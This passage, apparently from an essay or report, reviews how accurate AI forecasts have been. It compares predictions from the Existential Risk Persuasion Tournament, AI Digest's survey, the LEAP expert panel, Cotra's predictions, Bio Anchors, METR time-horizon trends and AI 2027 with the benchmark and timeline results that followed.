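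The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI capabilities, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
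| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three tests, these percentages presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI achieved. They are less damning than they look, because a forecaster with sound ranges would get figures that average 50% over many questions and are occasionally as low as 10%. A result at 7.2% is still inside a 90% interval, which excludes only the top and bottom 5%. However, every figure is below 50%, and the superforecasters' are all around 20% or lower, which does count against the forecasters. The tests are related, so a single surprise about language models could explain all three results.

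The Olympiad forecasts were further off. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so a probability of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a probability of 8.6% gets 0.84. The bias that Lehmann measured makes these forecasts look somewhat worse than they were. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about takeoff, had also given probabilities for this result.

Superforecasters and experts each had an advantage on some of the 38 questions, but they were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

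The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did but were no better overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. Both groups expected that technology to improve faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which is 60 times the actual amount.

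The 169 participants worked for four months, but individually they beat neither "no change" nor "continue the trend". Their median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat "no change". On these questions, it did only as well as "continue the trend", a rule that anyone could apply in a spreadsheet.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserve more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. The most accurate group was not clearly more or less worried than the others, and the correlations between accuracy and the long-run estimates, including those for AI, were all close to zero. The accurate forecasters therefore included both optimists and pessimists about AI risk.

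### Why skilled generalists did worst on AI

The superforecasters' forecasts were low partly because they were behind on the news. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, according to Steinhardt. Participants submitted these forecasts around July 2022, and Minerva reached 50.3% on June 30. Someone who knew about Minerva is unlikely to have been 95% sure that scores would rise by less than five points in two more years. Steinhardt acknowledges that some people may have run out of time to update. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva's result.

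By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The revised forecasts were still low. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, with another year of information, put the chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU, when a 95th percentile should have about a 5% chance of being exceeded. For the AI experts' 95th percentile the figures were 15% and 30%, so by the crowd's estimate their upper limits were too low as well. The actual scores seem to have landed just inside the superforecasters' limits. Ignorance of recent results can't fully explain the gap between the two groups, since it lasted through months of argument in which the experts could point those results out.

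Habit probably explains much of the rest. People become superforecasters by doing well on questions about politics, economics and conflict, where the status quo usually holds, so they learn to discount predictions of dramatic change. The *PNAS* study suggests that this is the right correction for technology as a whole. It also made their forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture more accurate than the experts', which were too optimistic. On MATH, the same habit probably led them to underestimate progress. Little in the test's history before June 2022 suggested a jump. Its creators had written in 2021 that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that larger models alone would not be enough for substantial progress.

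Low effort may have mattered too. Twenty dollars gives a forecaster little reason to research an unfamiliar benchmark, and the 2022 tournament had 172 questions. In 2022 Steinhardt had guessed that most AI researchers would do even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. A year later he found that AI experts were ahead of the generalists. To explain his mistake, he said that experts who register forecasts may be better than those who don't, and that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, where predictions weren't scored.

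These results don't show that AI experts are better judges of AI. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Progress then turned out to be fast in AI and slow in climate technology. This pattern could reflect real insight into AI or a general tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own field, and four AI questions are too few to tell which. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 are some evidence of insight, because they were about right both on a test where he could easily have predicted too much progress and on one where he could easily have predicted too little.

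Generalists can also forecast AI progress well. The Metaculus crowd, most of whom are not AI researchers, came first in Steinhardt's ranking. But Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast MATH scores were probably already following AI closely. They also made their forecasts just after Minerva's results had shown how quickly scores could rise, which Hypermind's forecasters could not have known in 2021.

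One of the tournament questions due in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts gave it 9%.

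## Forecasts made one or two years ahead

Most of the forecasts scored so far date from before ChatGPT. Since late 2024, several groups that had seen how quickly language models improve have made new forecasts with deadlines only a year or two away. Some of these forecasts were close, and AI exceeded others within months.

### Test scores and public concern in 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited 421 respondents, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers and found that half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys expected it much later, but AI Digest's definition of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks. Three-quarters of AI Digest's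 respondents saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Respondents predicted the best score by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
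| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong solution by human experts. The other figures are the share of tasks solved.

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but most of the FrontierMath forecasters answered after the top score had risen twelvefold. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. About two-thirds of the forecasters on the leaderboard answered after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A small crowd on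 Metaculus guessed too high. When 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), their median was 65.7%.

The biggest miss was on Cybench, partly because respondents were given an outdated starting score. AI Digest told them the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, halving the miss. Epoch AI also read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny.

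Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that developers work hard to improve their scores on this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the middle of its curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%.

Respondents did less well on questions about the wider world. At the time, OpenAI rated the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would too, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise to high. All three happened. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. But in spring 2025 AI Digest expected to leave the weapons question unresolved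 because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, and without that question the score is a respectable 0.14.

Respondents also expected the public to worry more than it did. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.45% named computers or advancing technology in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Respondents underestimated revenue, expecting the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did.

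### Short and long timelines scored about equally

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI found that the group with longer timelines was slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Respondents who expected HLMI much later were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected it sooner, so the short-term record does little to show which long-term view is right. The AI Futures Project pointed out that respondents had been about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI was on track for 2030. The same reasoning would also put AI on track for the later dates.

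Forecasters with short timelines tended to expect somewhat higher benchmark scores than those with long timelines. The larger disagreement may be about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027 whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view can expect scores to rise as fast as Lifland does but doubt that a high score means an AI can do the job, so a year of benchmark results can't settle this disagreement.

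Some forecasters with short timelines did very well. Three AI Futures Project staff members, including Daniel Kokotajlo, finished in the top tenth of 413 participants. Their forecasts were especially accurate on Cybench and public concern, and least accurate on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated AI progress. These three may not be typical, because staff could choose whether the organisers published their names.

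AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and added questions on uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up people's work. The survey closed on 25 January, and the organisers can't score the forecasts until the year ends.

### A panel of experts

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began surveying a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who answer new questions every month. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, so carelessness is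 less of a worry than in Steinhardt's contest.

The panel's economists and industry experts gave broadly similar answers, although economists are often assumed to be more sceptical about AI. When the institute compared the panel's four kinds of expert, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
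|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 18% in 2030 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of a score of at least 90% by 2030, and AI passed that level more than three years early. The public's median forecast was even lower, at 50%.

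The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, looks just as bad but is weaker evidence. The experts made their forecasts in November and December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 soon reached the score they expected for 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so the forecast of 14% for 2026 meant solving about two, and the forecast for 2030 meant solving five. The reader added that the four leading models had each solved only one problem but had together solved three different ones, so the jump to five was smaller than it looks in percentages.

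An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes these figures for software tasks. When LEAP asked for forecasts in April 2026, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. This was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges.

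The panel seems to have extended the old trend. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Her figure is for the 50% horizon, but if the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, it will rise from 1.5 hours in April to roughly 3.5 hours by the end of December. The forecasts for an eight-hour horizon are harder to explain, because the old trend would reach it in the second half of 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts apparently expected progress to continue as before until the end of the year and then slow sharply.

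Forecasts of how much people use AI at work have held up better. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. This hardly counts as an error, because the measurements are so uncertain. Murphy and colleagues cite a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, so the figure could already have been 5.7% a year earlier.

In mathematics, the panel did better than the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, but it still expected slower progress than occurred. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. AI apparently achieved this in September 2026, with the Navier–Stokes solution.

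### AGI in 2050

In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert still expected AGI in 2050. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

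The 2050 date assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if one interpolates between the experts' median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date, 2047, and the same 80% chance.

The panel had changed its views only a little after nine months of surprisingly good benchmark results. The institute twice asked members to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, on which electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel's benchmark forecasts are some reason to think 2050 is too late a date for AGI. But AGI, as the institute defines it, requires doing whole jobs well, and the panel has been roughly right so far on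 the one question about AI at work.

In another LEAP question, the institute described a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. It asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose this scenario as the closest match to reality, and the average expert said 23%. The institute first published this as a 23% chance of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two are as different as a candidate's expected share of the vote and her chance of winning.

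### Cotra's ten predictions

Test scores don't show whether AI can carry out a whole task, such as organising a party. In January 2026 Cotra published ten predictions about such tasks on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

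| Area | 80% prediction | Status | 20% prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
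| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference would publish | Arguably done |

Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open research questions. Her only doubt about the paper was whether AI had explained the results well enough for a journal to accept them. Logistics and video were roughly on track, and both kinds of game task were a bit ahead. Overall, she felt AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

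A simple count gives weaker support for that figure. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete five tasks by the end of the year, four of the easier ones and one of the harder. About 60% of the period had passed, so a steady pace would have produced three. AI had completed three, counting the story game, which was only probably done. Counting the mathematics paper as well makes four, a third faster than predicted. Her estimate therefore depends heavily on whether that paper counts, though she also considered how close AI had come on the unfinished tasks.

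Her forecast for software was more clearly wrong. In January the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for a model released in February. The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. Cotra now guessed that the true time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

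A year earlier she had made the opposite mistake in AI Digest's survey, overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, though she still came third. Lowering her 2026 estimates in response would have made them less accurate.

### Two trends and a curve

Todd compared different groups' forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had done better but were still too low. His own LEAP forecasts, which he calls rushed, predicted faster progress than most. Three were within his stated ranges, including a forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The other two were far too low. In one of them, made in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that score within five months.

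He blames this partly on often choosing figures about halfway between the older, slower trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Cotra did something similar with her time horizon forecast. The old trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real.

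Suppose an AI has a time horizon of five hours. In a year, the horizon will be about 16 hours if it doubles every seven months, or 40 if it doubles every four. A forecaster who can't tell which trend will hold might reasonably choose the midpoint, 28 hours. But if the faster trend holds, that forecast will be too low, and so will every other forecast made the same way, so a long list of low forecasts can come from this one judgement. Splitting the difference becomes an error when people keep doing it after the evidence has begun to favour one trend. Todd says that he stopped doing so by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

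He had also underestimated small gains at low benchmark scores. He now regards going from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. While a test is much too hard for AI, steady improvement barely raises the score. Scores then climb steeply and flatten as they approach 100%. A common way to model this is to assume that the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant factor. If the odds double at each step, a score that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. Extending a straight line from the first few scores therefore gives forecasts that are far too low, and extending one from the steep part soon gives forecasts that are too high. The forecasters who overshot on SWE-bench Verified may have extended the steep part.

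The S-curve doesn't explain everything, though. On FrontierMath, the odds doubled about four times when OpenAI announced o3, about once during all of 2025, and four and a half times in the first nine months of 2026. A forecaster who understood S-curves and extended the 2025 pace would still have predicted much too little progress for 2026.

### Which questions people ask

All these exercises concentrate on tasks that are easy to check, which are also the tasks AI developers find it easiest to train systems on. FrontierMath problems, for example, have answers that a computer can verify. Cotra remarks that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI than most work. AI was only on track or behind on her logistics tasks, which are harder to specify than the mathematics. Some of the apparent underestimation of AI therefore comes from asking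 about the areas where it improves fastest.

The people who wrote the questions also had views about the answers. AI Digest's survey tracked the kind of progress that matters most in AI 2027, and Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, decided how the questions resolved and how to score them. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. Cotra and Todd each chose which of their own forecasts to revisit, though both published embarrassing misses. This doesn't make the results wrong, but different questions could have led to a different conclusion about whether AI was ahead of expectations.

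Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people known for forecasting AI well earned that reputation mostly on technical questions, by taking trend lines seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. Their record on politics, the economy and culture is worse, and Nardo thinks those areas will increasingly determine what happens with AI. AI Digest's respondents fit this pattern, since their median forecast was within a point of the result on some of the hardest mathematics problems, but they expected more than three times as much public concern as there was.

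## Scenarios, trend lines and timeline models

Some forecasters describe a whole path, either by writing out what AI will be like each year or by building a model that calculates a date for AGI from its inputs. Others can check the early parts of the path long before the final date. But a forecaster can be right about the early years for reasons that have little to do with the later ones.

### Biological anchors

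In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential timelines model of the early 2020s. It forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, reviewed its record in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

The model starts with an estimate of how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Nobody knew, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation that all animal brains had performed during evolution. Others began with the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and averaged them.

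Next she estimated how much computation developers could afford each year. That amount grows when companies spend more and when chips get cheaper. Better algorithms also get more out of the same computation, and the total adjusted for this is called effective compute. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

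In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs, and those of a later version by Tom Davidson, with five years of data. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the models' projections. Most of the error came from algorithms, which had improved threefold a year rather than the projected 30% or so.

Cotra's main source for that 30% was a study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because image recognition was a narrow, well-defined problem that researchers could work on directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition was an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she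 had done "very little research" on this input.

Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI as about twelve powers of ten. Closing it would take roughly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Davidson's version, which also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. With the corrected growth rates, Crox got 2030.

Some readers noticed the weakness at the time. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress, and that using ranges would have made very early dates more probable.

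Alexander concludes that the model's date was about twenty years too late, judging by what forecasters now expect. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the date can't be scored yet, but the model's growth rate was wrong by a factor of three a year.

### METR's trend line

Forecasting from METR's time horizons is simpler, because it doesn't involve guessing how much computation AGI requires. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI systems the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because it requires more reliable success.

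In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the pace since 2024 looked more like a doubling every three to five months, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) points out that this rested on only six data points. METR added longer tasks in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. The same post estimates tenfold growth a year since 2024, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, takes up a sizable share of training compute.

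The best 80% horizon in METR's first report was about 15 minutes. Fourteen months later, in May 2026, METR published its figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Extending the headline trend, a doubling every seven months, would have given one hour, and extending the tentative faster trend, a doubling every four months, would have given 2.8 hours. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed its tasks in between, but the headline trend was clearly too slow and the faster one was about right.

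Choosing the faster trend in 2025 would have been risky. That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that forecasters should use the long-run rate, because a recent burst of progress might be noise or temporary. This advice is normally sound, but here it would have produced a forecast only a third as high as the result.

The measurements are getting less reliable as the horizons get longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was still 2.3 times the central estimate. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could do almost all of them. Forecasts that depend on horizons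 of weeks or months are therefore getting harder to check as their predicted dates approach.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, and the people METR timed were neither top experts nor familiar with the tasks. An expert familiar with the tasks would finish sooner, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded all 35 of the story's predictions for the first three years.

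| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Kokotajlo was right about 19 of the 35 predictions and clearly wrong about 7. His accuracy was lower for years further ahead, falling from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

He and his AI 2027 co-authors say he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and American controls on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the controls came in late 2022, while he had expected them in mid-2024. AI also first beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years before he expected. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda, which did not happen.

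This is an impressive record for a scenario written in 2021, but it is hard to say how impressive. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to the events in the story, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and nobody else wrote a comparable scenario for the same years.

### "Situational Awareness"

In a long essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He based this mostly on extending trends. He expected computing power and better algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, so that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year.

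That is very close to the 10.7-fold growth that Crox used for 2020 to 2025. Nathan Delisle audited the essay after a year and found the pace roughly supported, though individual models landed well above or below the line. Aschenbrenner already had most of the data, so this is a success for trend extrapolation. Investment in data centres has since grown even faster than he projected.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, which supports the prediction if "outpace" refers to individual tasks. Otherwise, the prediction is too vague to judge. Jamie Harris, who evaluated the essay in March 2026, thought the leap in ability had felt less shocking than he had suggested it would.

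Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was his prediction that models anyone can download would fade as American companies kept their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026, Chinese developers were releasing such models only three to six months behind the leaders. The very best models are still proprietary, but the case for guarding models and algorithms as national secrets, as he wanted companies to do, is weaker if a rival can download something nearly as good within half a year.

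His boldest predictions are still unresolved. He expected AI that can do a researcher's job by the end of 2027, and a US government AGI project in 2027 or 2028.

### AI 2027 and its pace

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were later. One of them, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, called the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile forecast for speed, and so would have expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

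In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in February. For each numerical prediction, they calculated a pace multiplier, which is the actual progress divided by the progress AI 2027 predicted over the same period. If AI 2027 predicted a rise of ten points in six months and the actual rise was five, the multiplier is 0.5.

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
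|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest US rival | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Uplift at the end of 2025 | Well above its level in early 2025 | About the level assumed for early 2025 |
| Total computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| Largest single training run | Much larger than before | Probably no larger than in February 2025 |

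The scenario's clearest failure was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted a gain of 13 points and the actual gain was 2.5. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, most of the predictions without numbers also held up, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that few people outside specialised work would use them. Some were easy to get right, such as the passage on how companies write down rules for their models' behaviour, which was already true when they published it.

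Their overall figure was about 65% of the predicted pace, but it depends on the averaging method. They grouped the 15 predictions by subject so that the seven about computing power wouldn't dominate, and averaging the groups gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping seems the better choice, even though it makes their predictions look less accurate, because their main uncertainty is about how much ability a given amount of computing power produces.

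AI 2027 appeared in early April 2025, and its takeoff runs from about January 2027 to January 2028, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start 32 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65) and end after 51.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as written) | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
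| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Allowing for that moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In July 2026 they added a note to the February grading that raised the estimated pace to about 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%. Part of that rise may come from a change in method. The August version drops older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and so leaves out the SWE-bench miss. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it means the February and August figures don't measure quite the same thing.

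The August review also covered the scenario's account of mid-2026, which the authors judged less accurate. In AI 2027, the Chinese government has by then merged the country's AI projects and made computing power its priority, but they saw no sign of this. They also thought no real company was as secure against hackers as the scenario's OpenBrain. Their largest error was on how much the public cares about AI, though they wondered whether they had picked a poor survey to measure it. The scenario's gap between Chinese and American models was about right, at six months compared with about seven in reality.

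Stretching the whole timetable by one number assumes that the later part of the scenario will slip in proportion to the earlier part. That is doubtful because the two parts have different causes. AI 2027 mostly continues existing trends until the end of 2026, but its 2027 takeoff happens because AI speeds up AI research. Uplift, the measure closest to that speedup, had the lowest multiplier, about 0.17.

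Lifland and colleagues have a fair reply. They now think that they overestimated uplift in early 2025, but that it is growing at about the rate they expected. Uplift would then reach any given level late, but the delay would stay constant. They accept that reality is behind schedule on uplift and say that "pace" is an awkward way to describe it. Their reply depends on the accuracy of their estimates, though, because nobody observes uplift directly.

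Time horizons show the same difficulty. In February, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 model. But that run reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May, so it would have to double about every six weeks to get there. The model's curve stays close to an ordinary exponential at first and steepens later, so the early match provided little evidence about whether the steep part would come.

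### The timeline model and its critics

There are two figures, 1.04 and 0.66, because AI 2027 published the wrong graph. The graph showed time horizons shooting upwards in 2027, and the AI 2027 team later plotted new results on it as evidence that they were on track. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist titotal showed that the curve did not come from the model. The caption gave each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and the final data point was plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15. Eli Lifland, who had built much of the model, confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of it. He then plotted real runs of the model that reached the milestone in March 2027, and these rose more slowly at first. The same METR data are a third behind the published curve (0.66) and slightly ahead of the real runs (1.04).

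The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's time horizons until they reached the length the forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. It gave roughly equal weight to an exponential curve and a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

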